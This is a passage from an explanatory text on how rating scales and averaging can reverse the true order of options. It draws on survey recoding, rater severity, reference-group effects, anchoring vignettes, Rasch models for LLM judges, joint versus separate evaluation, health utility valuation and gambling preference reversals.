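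Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the exercise for 16 papers on other subjects in the five leading economics journals. When they allowed any recoding, 58 percent of coefficients for trust could change sign, as could 56 percent for attitudes to risk and 44 percent for political preferences. The figure for wellbeing in the same journals was 41 percent. These are again worst-case figures, but they give no reason to single out happiness surveys.

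### Which of two effects is larger

Researchers often use surveys to find out which of two things matters more. They do this by comparing two coefficients, whose ratio is much less stable than the sign of either one. Recoding the scale can't reverse a coefficient's sign if all the bₖ for that variable have the same sign. The ratio stays the same under every recoding only if the two variables affect every part of the scale in the same proportion, which Kaiser and Lepinteur say never happens in practice.

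One example uses more than 1.2 million answers to the Gallup Daily poll, an American survey. No recoding can change the sign of the negative coefficient for unemployment or the positive coefficient for income. With equal steps, someone with the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year to make up for unemployment. If C can be as large as 0.20, the amount could be from $186,000 to $312,000.

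A ratio can also cross 1, and then the order of the two effects reverses. In the same data, having a partner adds 1.03 times as much to life evaluation as multiplying income by 2.7. With C up to 0.20, that ratio ranges from 0.70 to 1.46. Both effects are certainly positive and highly significant, but we can't tell from the survey which is larger. Anyone choosing between two programs by their estimated effects on wellbeing faces the same problem. In Bond and Lang's result on inflation and unemployment, the trade-off also shifted well before either sign changed.

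### What recoding the categories leaves out

All of these counts depend on the assumption that variation within a category does not reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Kaiser and Lepinteur stated this as Assumption 2 in the first version of their paper. Let β be a variable's true effect and γ the part of it that occurs within categories, where ratings can't detect it. A regression on the ratings then estimates β − γ. The assumption requires γ either to have the opposite sign from β or to be smaller than β in size. This is the same as requiring β − γ to have the same sign as β, so the assumption doesn't explain why the sign should stay the same and has to be supported by evidence.

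The main evidence is that coefficients from whole-number ratings closely matched those from more exact answers, as we saw earlier. Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated this comparison in three other datasets, where people answered the two questions at different points in the survey. Across 42 coefficients, they found two apparent violations, one for higher education and one for gender.

That is reassuring about rounding in the middle of the scale, but it is much weaker evidence about the ends, because the finer scale also stopped at 0 and 10. Someone far happier than the minimum needed to answer 10 could not show it on either question. So neither question could have distinguished the extremely happy people in Bond and Lang's account of the neighborhood experiment from others who answered 10.

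Recoding also gives everyone the same new scale. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* treats equal steps and shared use of the scale as separate conditions, each of which can fail by degrees. C measures only how equal the steps are. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that C varies little with people's characteristics, apart from slightly more even steps among white and highly educated respondents. But two people can both have a C of 0 while one rates every experience two points lower than the other. The slider task couldn't detect this, because it fixed both ends of the line for everyone.

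Bond and Lang tested whether groups shared the same cut-points wherever a survey had at least four categories and they had the data. Assuming normal distributions, they rejected shared cut-points every time, including between married and single people, age groups, and countries.

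## Raters who use the scale differently

Bond and Lang's tests suggest that groups of people often place their cut-points differently, so the same number from two raters can stand for different judgements. The harm this does depends mostly on which raters rate which items.

### Strict and lenient raters

Severity is how low or high a rater's ratings run for options of the same quality. Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater agree that option A is one point better than option B:

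| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 3 | 2 |
| Lenient rater | 5 | 4 |

If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, B wins 4 to 3, although both raters would have put A first.

We can treat each rating as the quality of the option minus the severity of the rater. Averaging then gives

mean rating of A − mean rating of B = (quality of A − quality of B) − (mean severity of A's raters − mean severity of B's raters)

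The ratings reverse the true order when A is better than B but A's raters are stricter than B's by a larger margin. In this example, A's rater is two points stricter, and A is only one point better. If both people rate both options, the difference in strictness affects A and B equally, so A's mean rating is 4 and B's is 3.

Assigning raters to options at random also cancels differences in severity on average, but some error remains in any one study. If severity has a standard deviation of one point and 50 people rate each option, the gap in mean severity has a standard error of √(2/50), or 0.2 points. An option with a true lead of 0.2 points would then get the lower mean rating about 16 percent of the time. With 5,000 raters per option, the standard error falls to 0.02 points.

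A systematic reversal requires a link between how strict raters are and what they rate. On a review site, for example, diners choose their own restaurants. If stricter diners go to the better of two restaurants, collecting more reviews won't remove the difference in strictness between their raters.

A rater's standards can also drift over a session, which shifts the cut-points and can reverse two options even with a single rater. Suppose a rater becomes 0.02 points stricter with each text and reads 50 texts from system A followed by 50 from system B. B's texts come 50 places later on average, so they lose one point relative to A's. If B is better by less than a point, A gets the higher average rating. More raters don't help if they all read the texts in the same order and drift in the same way. Alternating the two systems reduces the error to 0.02 points, and a new random order for each rater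 removes it on average.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found a related order effect in language models. They asked nine models ten questions about how hateful a comment was, then asked the questions in reverse order. Most of the models became less likely to choose the more hateful categories, and the change was significant for four of them. For one, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next category up fell by almost half. This is only indirect evidence about drift, because all the questions were about the same comment and appeared in one prompt.

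### Raters who spread their ratings widely

Having everyone rate everything does not cancel differences in range. Here four people rate both options:

| Rater | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Mean | 3.25 | 3.50 | −0.25 |

Three of the four prefer A, but B has the higher mean because the fourth rater uses the whole scale.

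If the group's preference is defined by majority, this is a reversal. If it is defined by average utility, the answer depends on why the fourth rater's numbers are so far apart, which we can't learn from the ratings alone. This rater may care four times as much as each of the others, in which case B has the higher average utility and the mean is right. Or the rater may care no more than anyone else and simply like to use the ends of the scale. In that case, A's average lead is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or half a point, and the mean reverses the order.

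Z-scoring each rater's answers assumes the second explanation. With only two options, it gives every rater who has a preference an equal vote.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of two raters on a scale from 0 to 100, one who uses only 0 to 10 and another who uses only 90 to 100. They argue that averaging favors the rater with the larger numbers. This is a risk if the two rate different texts. But if both rate every text, each has a ten-point range and therefore the same potential influence on the ranking. A rater who uses 0 to 100 has up to ten times the influence of one who uses 45 to 55.

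People in different countries seem to use rating scales differently. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* compared how 5,162 high school students answered 57 seven-point items. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, and American students chose the extremes most often. If the students' feelings were equally strong, a pooled average would give an American student's preference more weight than a Japanese student's.

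### When utilities can be averaged across people

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities don't determine how much weight each person should get. In an earlier example, X had a higher average utility than Y, 0.63 to 0.47, although two of the three people preferred Y. Multiplying all the utilities of the third person, who preferred X, by 0.1 wouldn't change any choice this person would make between gambles, but the averages would become 0.36 for X and 0.41 for Y, putting Y ahead.

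Boutilier (2003) studied this problem for software that makes decisions on a user's behalf without knowing the user's exact utilities. Such software can average over the utility functions the user might have, but its decisions then depend on how it represents each function. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, Boutilier proved that a condition called extremum equivalence is enough to make the average meaningful, provided that preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about gambles on a better and a worse outcome. Extremum equivalence has two parts:

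- Everyone agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst.
- Everyone gives the best outcome the same value, and everyone gives the worst outcome the same lower value, which cannot be negative.

Fixing the values of two outcomes sets the zero and the unit of each person's scale, so nobody can multiply one person's utilities by 0.1 anymore.

This makes the average well defined, but it does so by stipulation, giving someone who barely cares about the outcome the same range as someone who cares a great deal. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person and the group as a whole maximize expected utility, and the group follows any preference its members all share, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and extremum equivalence is one way of choosing them.

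Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think the condition could hold for machine translation, where raters can see one correct and one incorrect translation of each sentence and put these at the top and bottom of the scale. They note that the annual WMT translation competition has come fairly close to this since 2017, with continuous scales, correct reference translations and professional translators as raters.

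Open-ended writing has no equivalent of the correct translation to mark the top of the scale for every reader. One reader may consider a story ideal while another finds it mediocre. If both were given that story as the top of the scale, they would assign the same number to an outcome they value differently.

### People who compare themselves with their neighbors

In most international surveys, people rate their own lives and nobody else's. Each country's raters are therefore entirely different people, and severity can't cancel.

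*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) argues that the resulting errors are predictable because people judge themselves against those around them, which it calls the reference-group effect. If men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another, a man of 5 feet 9 in the first may give himself a higher rating for height ("fairly tall") than a man of 5 feet 11 in the second ("fairly short").

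This reverses the order of two men, but it reverses the order of two countries only under stricter conditions. Suppose people subtract a fraction λ of their country's average from their own level before they answer. A country's mean rating is then (1 − λ) times its true average. If λ is between 0 and 1, the difference between countries shrinks, and at λ = 1 it disappears. It changes direction only if λ is greater than 1, or if people are badly wrong about what is normal in their country.

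Heine and colleagues examined the common belief that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans. In 76 published comparisons of ratings on related scales, 42 fit this belief and 34 went the other way, which is no better than chance. Yet when they showed 14 university specialists on Japan a standard 23-item questionnaire, most of the specialists expected a difference in line with the belief on every item.

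They then varied the comparison group. The participants were 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. All of them answered the questionnaire three times, once as usual, once comparing themselves with most Japanese people and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. These are the mean scores for interdependence, or how much people put relationships and groups first:

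| Comparison | Canadians | Japanese | Japanese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 3.21 | 2.98 | −0.23 |
| People from the other country | 2.50 | 3.24 | +0.74 |
| People from their own country | 3.35 | 2.62 | −0.73 |

The first difference is not significant, but the other two are, and they have opposite signs. So changing the comparison group can reverse the order. But these results don't show which order is true, because people who believe a false stereotype about the other country would also answer this way.

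To avoid this problem, Heine and colleagues compared groups within the same country, who presumably share a standard. Asian Canadians scored higher on interdependence than European Canadians (3.34 to 3.19), and Japanese students who had never spent time in a Western country scored higher than those who had (3.23 to 3.11). Both differences fit the specialists' view. When the two countries were compared, though, Canadians scored significantly higher than Japanese (3.29 to 3.15).

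About two fifths of the Canadians in that comparison were of Asian descent, which may explain the apparent reversal. European Canadians averaged 3.19 and Japanese students without Western experience averaged 3.23, nearly a tie and in the expected direction. If the specialists are right, the ratings mostly hid the difference.

*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compared several measures of conscientiousness with behavioral and demographic predictors across countries. The predictors correlated strongly with perceptions of national character, but not with people's ratings of themselves or their peers.

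Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute that the effect is a serious problem. Using two large international surveys, they compared people's ratings of their own social and economic position with national income. People in richer countries rated themselves higher, whereas ratings and income should be unrelated if people judged themselves only against their compatriots. They conclude that researchers can take differences between countries at face value with more confidence.

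This is good evidence against a reversal for wealth. But mean ratings rise with the true averages whenever λ is below 1, so the correlation can be strong even with a good deal of shrinkage. People may also know more about foreign incomes than about how much foreigners defer to a group. Heine and colleagues expected the effect to be weaker for some questions, such as life satisfaction, where people may rely on their own feelings instead of comparing themselves with others.

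### Rating the same imaginary people

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced a way to measure such differences in standards. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. People in China rated their say higher, but correcting for the difference in standards reversed the order, according to the Harvard blog post *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*. The corrected order is far more plausible, because Mexican voters had ended seven decades of one-party rule in 2000 and China has no competitive national elections.

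The correction uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. In one, a woman has no clean drinking water, and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who is about to win. In another, the neighbors are collecting signatures for a petition. Respondents rate how much say each character has in government, using the same scale they use for themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in these ratings reflect differences in standards.

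Two invented respondents show how the correction works:

| | Own say | Character with almost no say | Character with a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in China | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Respondent in Mexico | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The respondent in China gives the higher self-rating, but ranks below even the character with almost no say, while the respondent in Mexico ranks between the two characters. In the simplest version of the method, the researcher replaces each self-rating with this relative position. Another version is an ordered probit model in which the cut-points vary with respondents' characteristics. It needs vignette ratings from only some respondents, which makes the survey cheaper.

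King and colleagues could check the method for eyesight against an eye chart test. People in China rated their own vision higher than people in Slovakia rated theirs, but the test showed that the Slovaks saw substantially better. Adjusting the ratings with the vignettes corrected the order. This is stronger evidence of a reversal than the results on collectivism, because the eye chart doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

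The method assumes that people apply the same standards to the characters as to themselves, and that they all understand each character's situation as the same level of the thing measured. The second assumption looks doubtful for political influence. In the 2004 data, only about 35 percent of respondents put the five characters in the intended order, even if we count ties as correct. If we count ties as wrong, fewer than 1 percent did, although that is a harsh test with only five categories. Some respondents may have been careless, but people may also disagree about whether a petition gives someone more influence than a sympathetic candidate does.

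Vignettes can also remove a difference without reversing it. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues (2011) found that women rated their health better than men did, but that the difference disappeared after adjustment for women's more optimistic use of the scale.

### Why rankings are not always safer

Replacing each rater's numbers with a ranking removes differences in severity and range, but it works only if each rater sees more than one option. When one person rates only A and another rates only B, there are no rankings to use, and without the numbers we can only guess which option is better.

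Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that we can pick the better of two items more reliably than by guessing, even if each rater turns quality into scores in any way that gives better items higher scores. Two raters each score one of the items, and a coin toss determines who scores which.

Simply choosing the item with the higher score doesn't always beat guessing. If one rater always scores higher than the other, that rater's item always wins, and it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every other fixed rule also fails to beat guessing in some cases. Their solution adds chance to the decision:

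1. Take the difference d between the two scores, ignoring its sign.
2. Convert d into a number w between 0 and 1 that rises with d, such as d/(1 + d).
3. Choose the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, and the other item otherwise.

A large difference makes the rule almost certain to choose the higher score, and a tiny one makes it close to a coin toss.

With the strict and lenient raters from earlier, it works as follows:

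| Who rates A | A's score | B's score | d | w | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Lenient rater | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 87.5% |

The two cases are equally likely, so the rule chooses A 56.25 percent of the time. Guessing is right 50 percent of the time, and so is always choosing the higher score.

The rule works because the raters' difference in severity helps A in one case and hurts it by the same amount in the other, while A's higher quality helps it in both. A's misleading loss is therefore smaller than its correct win, and the rule gives less weight to small differences.

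The general proof is short. Let f and g be the two raters' scoring functions, and let a and b be the qualities of A and B, with a > b. A's lead is f(a) − g(b) under one assignment and g(a) − f(b) under the other. These add up to

[f(a) − f(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)]

Both brackets are positive because each rater would score A higher. So either A leads in both cases, or its lead in one is larger than its deficit in the other. Since w rises with the difference, the average chance of choosing A is more than one half.

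This result assumes that raters never give two items the same score. With Likert ratings they often do, but the rule still can't do worse than guessing. It is right half the time if both raters would put A and B in the same category, because the sum is then zero, and more than half the time if at least one rater would separate them.

With many raters, Wang and Shah pair each score for A with one for B, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. They prove that this always beats guessing, while comparing means or medians sometimes doesn't. For example, a single rater who gives extremely high scores can determine which mean is higher. This risk is smaller on a five-point item, where no rater can shift a score by more than four points.

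The rule also extends to raters who each score a pair of items from a longer list. The extended rule starts with an order that agrees with every rater's ranking, then uses the scores to decide between some adjacent items whose order the rankings leave open. If every true order is equally likely before any scores are seen, this recovers the full order more often than any method that uses rankings alone.

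However, when raters all use the scale in the same way, the higher score is always right, so adding chance introduces errors. In one simulation with two raters, the rule made about 25 percent fewer errors than guessing when both scored accurately, and about 9 percent fewer when one scored everything a full point too high.

The theorem also depends on the coin toss. If the strict rater always gets A, the rule chooses A only 25 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when diners choose their own restaurants or when countries rate themselves. It still refutes the claim that only rankings contain usable information, but it doesn't support simple averaging.

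### Estimating each rater's severity

Another approach is to estimate how strict each rater is and correct for it. Psychologists and educational researchers often use models that build on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the version for several raters, the many-facet Rasch model, the chance of a rating of k relative to a rating of k − 1 is

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

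Here θ is the quality of the thing rated, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater and τₖ is the threshold for category k. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. If one rater is one unit more severe than another, the more severe rater's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent categories are about 2.7 times lower.

The model can separate severity from quality only if the items that raters score overlap. If one rater gives A a 3 and another gives B a 4, we can't tell whether A is worse or its rater is stricter. Suppose a third rater scores both and gives A a 4 and B a 3. If we use a simple model where a rating is quality minus severity, A is one point better than B, so the first rater must be two points stricter than the second.

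Overlap doesn't guarantee good estimates if each rater gives only a few scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, the program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried to adjust for differences between reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful".

Researchers have recently applied Rasch models to AI evaluation, where LLM judges may also differ in their standards. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that, without a correction for these differences, a system with a lenient judge can outrank a better one with a strict judge. They combine the Rasch formula with a model of paired comparisons and apply the combined model to MT-Bench, a set of conversations used to compare chatbots. The corrected and uncorrected rankings have a Kendall rank correlation of 0.80, so they order roughly one pair of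 systems in ten differently.

This doesn't show that severity caused the disagreements, because Katoch and colleagues report no severity estimates. They find that judges favor longer answers. They also estimate a preference for models from the judge's own family, but give no margin of error, and report a preference for the answer in second position, but with an interval that includes zero.

Sachdeva and Boudol measured severity using social media comments that thousands of people had rated for hatefulness. They placed nine language models on the scale derived from the human ratings. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they chose the more hateful categories more readily. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52). A study could therefore rank two sets of comments incorrectly if people rated one set and a model rated the other, or if the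 study changed models halfway through.

The models and the people still ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92 when the researchers built a separate scale from the models' ratings. But a single severity value for each model did not fully describe its ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol found that severity changed significantly with the group a comment targeted in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group they tested. For comments about Muslims, all nine models chose the more hateful categories more readily than their overall severity predicted, while most chose them less readily for comments about gay people.

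Having every judge rate every item does not cancel out severity that varies by item. A judge who rates both A and B but is two points more lenient toward B will rate B higher even if A is one point better.

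## Rating one option at a time versus choosing between options

So far, raters have differed from one another, but a single rater's judgement of an option can also change with how the researcher asks for it. Someone who rates Y higher than X may still choose X when the two are side by side. This conflict arises because the person weighs the options differently in the two tasks, not because of averaging or rounding.

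Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge an option by itself, and joint evaluation when they see two or more together. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) treats these as the ends of a continuum, because someone who rates options one after another can still remember the earlier ones. In the purest form of separate evaluation, each person sees only one option, and the researcher compares the averages of different groups.

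### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to buy a second-hand music dictionary for $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, while the rest saw only one and believed the store had no other.

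Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one (t = 7.11). Those who saw only one offered more, on average, for the intact dictionary. This second difference is not significant by itself (t = 1.69, p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions is (t = 4.56).

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know a torn cover is bad. So the cover largely determines the price when they see one dictionary, and the number of entries matters more when they see two.

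We can turn this into a condition for a reversal. Suppose X is better on the hard attribute and Y is better on the easy one. Let H and E be the sizes of these two leads when people see both options, with H larger than E. If people who see one option give the hard attribute only a fraction w of its weight, then

X's lead in joint evaluation = H − E

X's lead in separate evaluation = wH − E

The order reverses exactly when w is less than E/H. If both attributes are equally hard to evaluate and lose the same fraction of their weight, X's lead in separate ratings is w(H − E), so X stays ahead.

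An experiment by Hsee and colleagues suggests how small w can be. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a score in an invented exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.13 and one with 1,400 points an average of 5.84. When students knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. The 300-point difference raised the average rating by 5.26 when students knew the range and by 0.71 when they didn't, about 13 percent as much.

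Hsee also showed that telling people the typical range of an attribute can eliminate a reversal. In one experiment, 202 students priced two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. Everyone learned that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most models fell between 0.002 and 0.012 percent.

| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
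|---|---|---|
| Saw both, no range | $228 | $204 |
| Saw one, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Saw both, knew the range | $222 | $186 |
| Saw one, knew the range | $222 | $177 |

When students knew the range, the two formats produced the same preference. There was also no reversal in a third experiment, in which students saw two quality scores for televisions that meant nothing to them. The formula predicts this when both attributes are equally hard to evaluate. This is better evidence for Hsee's account than the dictionary results, because the products stayed the same and only the students' knowledge changed.

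Ratings, like prices, can favor a different option than a direct choice does. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 study of a dispute between neighbors, in which 75 percent of people who saw two settlements together found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher. In another study, people voted for a candidate who would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction over one who would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. They rated the candidate with the clean record more favorably when they evaluated the two separately.

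### When a part gets a higher price than the whole

*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed the possibility that a music student may simply care about torn covers by comparing two sets of dinnerware, one of which contained everything in the other. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. This left 31 intact pieces, and a buyer could throw the other nine away.

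The 104 students imagined finding the dinnerware in a clearance sale at a store where sets usually cost $30 to $60.

| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Both differences are significant. The separate prices rank the worse set higher, unless people would pay to avoid owning six extra cups and a saucer. Recoding or larger samples wouldn't correct this order, because students who saw the larger set really did value it less.

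Hsee found the same pattern on a rating scale. Of 83 students, some imagined receiving a $45 scarf from a store whose scarves cost $5 to $50, and the others imagined receiving a $55 coat from a store whose coats cost $50 to $500. They rated the giver's generosity from 0 to 6, and the average was 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat. The students apparently compared the scarf with other scarves and the coat with other coats. One rater's ratings cannot reverse the order of two outcomes if the cut-points between ratings stay fixed, but here the cut-points in effect moved with the product.

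Hsee notes that nobody in the separate conditions knowingly preferred less, since they could not know a better option existed. A replication with 403 participants supports the main finding. According to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk by the replicators, the separate-evaluation effect was 0.76 standard deviations for dinnerware, against 0.97 in the original, and 0.99 for the gifts, against 0.70. Support for the opposite preference in joint evaluation was weaker, which leaves some doubt about how reliably people correct themselves when they see both options, but the separate prices were still in the wrong order.

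### Three ways to value a state of health

The choice of question has practical consequences in health economics. Economists often compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, which they calculate by multiplying each year of life by a score for the patient's health. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0. They use three methods to set the scores in between.

A visual analogue scale is a line with a label at each end. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of patients' preferences between two cancer operations, used a 100-millimeter line from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health". Patients read a description of each health state and put a cross on the line. Researchers commonly ask people to space the states so that the distances match how much better one is than another. If a person puts death at d and a state at x, we can rescale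 the answer to (x − d)/(100 − d), which puts death at 0 and perfect health at 1.

In a standard gamble, the patient chooses between living in the health state for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of perfect health and probability 1 − p of death within a week. The interviewer starts with p at 100 percent, then tries 0 percent, and keeps alternating between high and low values until the patient can't decide. If that happens at p = 0.8, the state is worth 0.8, just as the holiday in Bangkok was worth 0.75 earlier.

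In a time trade-off, people consider giving up years of life instead of accepting a risk of death. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, patients imagined living in a health state for ten years and then dying, and said how many of those years they would give up to be in full health. The value of the state is 1 minus the share of time given up, so someone who would give up three years values the state at 0.7. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* points out that this method requires that the value of a state not depend on how long it lasts.

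The three methods give different values. Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, note that standard gambles typically give the highest values and rating scales the lowest. One common explanation is attitude to risk. Unlike marking a line, accepting a gamble means risking death, so many people demand a high chance of success even when they rate their health as poor.

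### Converting ratings into utilities

If ratings and gambles differed only by a fixed curve, researchers could use the cheap method and convert the results. The health economist George Torrance proposed such a curve:

1 − SG = (1 − RS)^β

SG is the standard gamble value, RS is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the researcher estimates. If β is 2, a state with a rating of 0.5 has a standard gamble value of 1 − 0.5², or 0.75.

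For any positive β, the curve rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. If the same curve applies to every state, ratings put single states in the same order as their utilities.

Averaging ratings can reverse a preference. Suppose again that β = 2. Treatment X leaves every patient in a state rated 0.5, while treatment Y restores half its patients to full health and leaves the other half in a state rated 0.1.

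| | Mean rating | Mean standard gamble value |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Treatment Y | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The problem of unequal steps arises here too, because the curve makes a step near the bottom of the scale worth more than an equal step near the top.

The reversal can also occur when economists compare treatments by how much patients gain. Suppose one treatment moves patients from 0.2 to 0.4 on the rating scale, and another moves patients from 0.6 to 0.85. The second has the larger gain in ratings, 0.25 against 0.20. On the standard gamble scale, the first moves patients from 0.36 to 0.64 and the second from 0.84 to 0.98, so the first gains 0.28 and the second 0.14. A health service that funded the treatment with the larger gain in ratings would pick the one with half the gain in utility. A similar question arises for standard gamble values, and *Comparing increments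 in utility of health* discusses Torrance's proposal to ask people directly whether going from 0.2 to 0.4 is as good as going from 0.6 to 0.8.

A researcher who knew β could avoid both errors by converting every rating before averaging or subtracting. But McCabe and Stevens (2004), in *Visual Analogue Scales*, report that no single power curve fits all studies, and that other curves sometimes fit better within a study. In British data, *Mapping between Visual Analogue Scale and Standard Gamble data* found an average error of 0.135 for the power curve and 0.025 for a cubic one. The power curve's average error is almost as large as the second treatment's gain in utility.

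The power curve also has the wrong shape for some time trade-offs. *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations onto standard gamble* found that when interviewers used boards and cards, time trade-off values were higher than ratings for mild states but lower for severe ones. Torrance's curve can't fit this pattern, because its values between 0 and 1 are either all above the ratings or all below them. An S-shaped curve could fit it and would still rank single states in the same order as the ratings.

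In *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, ratings were about 0.25 lower than standard gamble values, and the gap did not differ significantly between the twelve items. An exactly constant gap would not change the order of averages or the order of gains. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the gap is constant, and if both methods set death at 0 and full health at 1, the gap must be zero at both ends.

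All these conversions assume that a state's rating depends only on that state. Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested this with 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam, each of whom rated six health states. Four states were the same for everyone, while the other two differed between versions of the questionnaire. The ratings of the shared states depended on how many better states were on the list. This can't reverse the order of two states on the same list, which the students had already put in order, but it can reverse two states from different lists if the better one appears among even better states and the worse one among very bad states.

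McCabe and Stevens conclude that health economists should give up visual analogue scales, although they acknowledge two studies in which ratings became consistent after a correction for the other states on the list. Parkin and Devlin defend the scales, arguing that this kind of economic evaluation doesn't need values based on any particular theory of utility, so researchers should choose a method by how well it performs. Their argument answers the complaint that ratings involve no risk, but it doesn't justify using ratings that depend on what else is on the list, because that dependence is a failure of performance.

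### States that people rank above death but avoid

No conversion curve can resolve a disagreement about which of two states is better. These disagreements occur most often over whether a severe state is better than death.

In a 1997 study by Robinson, Dolan and Williams, a majority of people rated certain poor health states above death on a visual analogue scale. Many of the same people then chose death over ten years in those states. The researchers thought people tended to put death at the bottom of the scale automatically and paid little attention to how long the poor health would last.

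In *A New Preference Reversal in Health Utility Measurement* (2007, published in *Health Economics* in 2009), Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades examined this conflict more carefully. Interviewers visited 300 adults in Spain and gave them cards describing death and five states of health after a stroke. The participants ranked the cards, rated them from 0 to 100, and then chose between two treatments, each with a 75 percent chance of restoring normal health. The patient would die if the high-dose treatment failed, but would live on in one of the five states if the low-dose treatment failed.

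The treatments differ only in what happens after failure, so anyone who thinks the state is better than death should choose the low dose. Many people didn't:

| State, with 150 people asked about each | Ranked it above death but chose the high dose | Ranked it below death but chose the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted in work, family or social life | 12 | 0 |
| Unable to live independently | 35 | 0 |
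| Needs help with walking or washing | 49 | 1 |
| Bedridden | 21 | 0 |

Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades report higher rates, up to 43 percent, because they also count people who were indifferent in only one of the tasks. Nobody showed a reversal involving the mildest state, which caused symptoms but hardly interfered with daily life.

The majority preference also reversed for the state in which patients need help with walking or washing. Of the 150 people, 110 ranked this state above death, but 87 chose the treatment that risked death and 53 chose the one that risked the state.

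Carelessness is unlikely to explain the reversals, because the errors would have to run almost entirely in one direction. People could also revise earlier answers during the interview. When interviewers returned to 50 of them two or three weeks later, all gave the same ranking as before, and about half of those who had reversed did so again.

A second experiment, with 100 people, tested whether ranking and rating had caused the earlier study's conflict between ratings and choices. People rated nothing, and their rankings came from repeated choices. They said which state they would choose to be in, the interviewer removed that card, and they chose again from the rest. A third of them still placed the state with walking and washing problems above death and then took the treatment that risked death. So people's answers also conflicted between two ways of choosing.

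Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades offer two possible reasons. A patient whose low-dose treatment fails has to live with the disappointment, while a patient who dies does not. People may also have moral objections to choosing death outright, which matter less when death is only a risk.

A time trade-off can also contradict a choice. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades describe an earlier study in which most people preferred living 10 years with migraine five days a week to living 20 years with it. Yet when they named a shorter, healthy life that would be as good as each option, they usually gave more years for the 20 than for the 10. They seem to have answered with a fixed proportion of the years mentioned in the question.

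### Bets that people choose but price lower

The best-known conflict of this kind involves gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for average winnings of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for average winnings of $3.94.

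Students first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. In some experiments they gave the lowest price at which they would sell the bet, and in one they gave the highest price they would pay for it.

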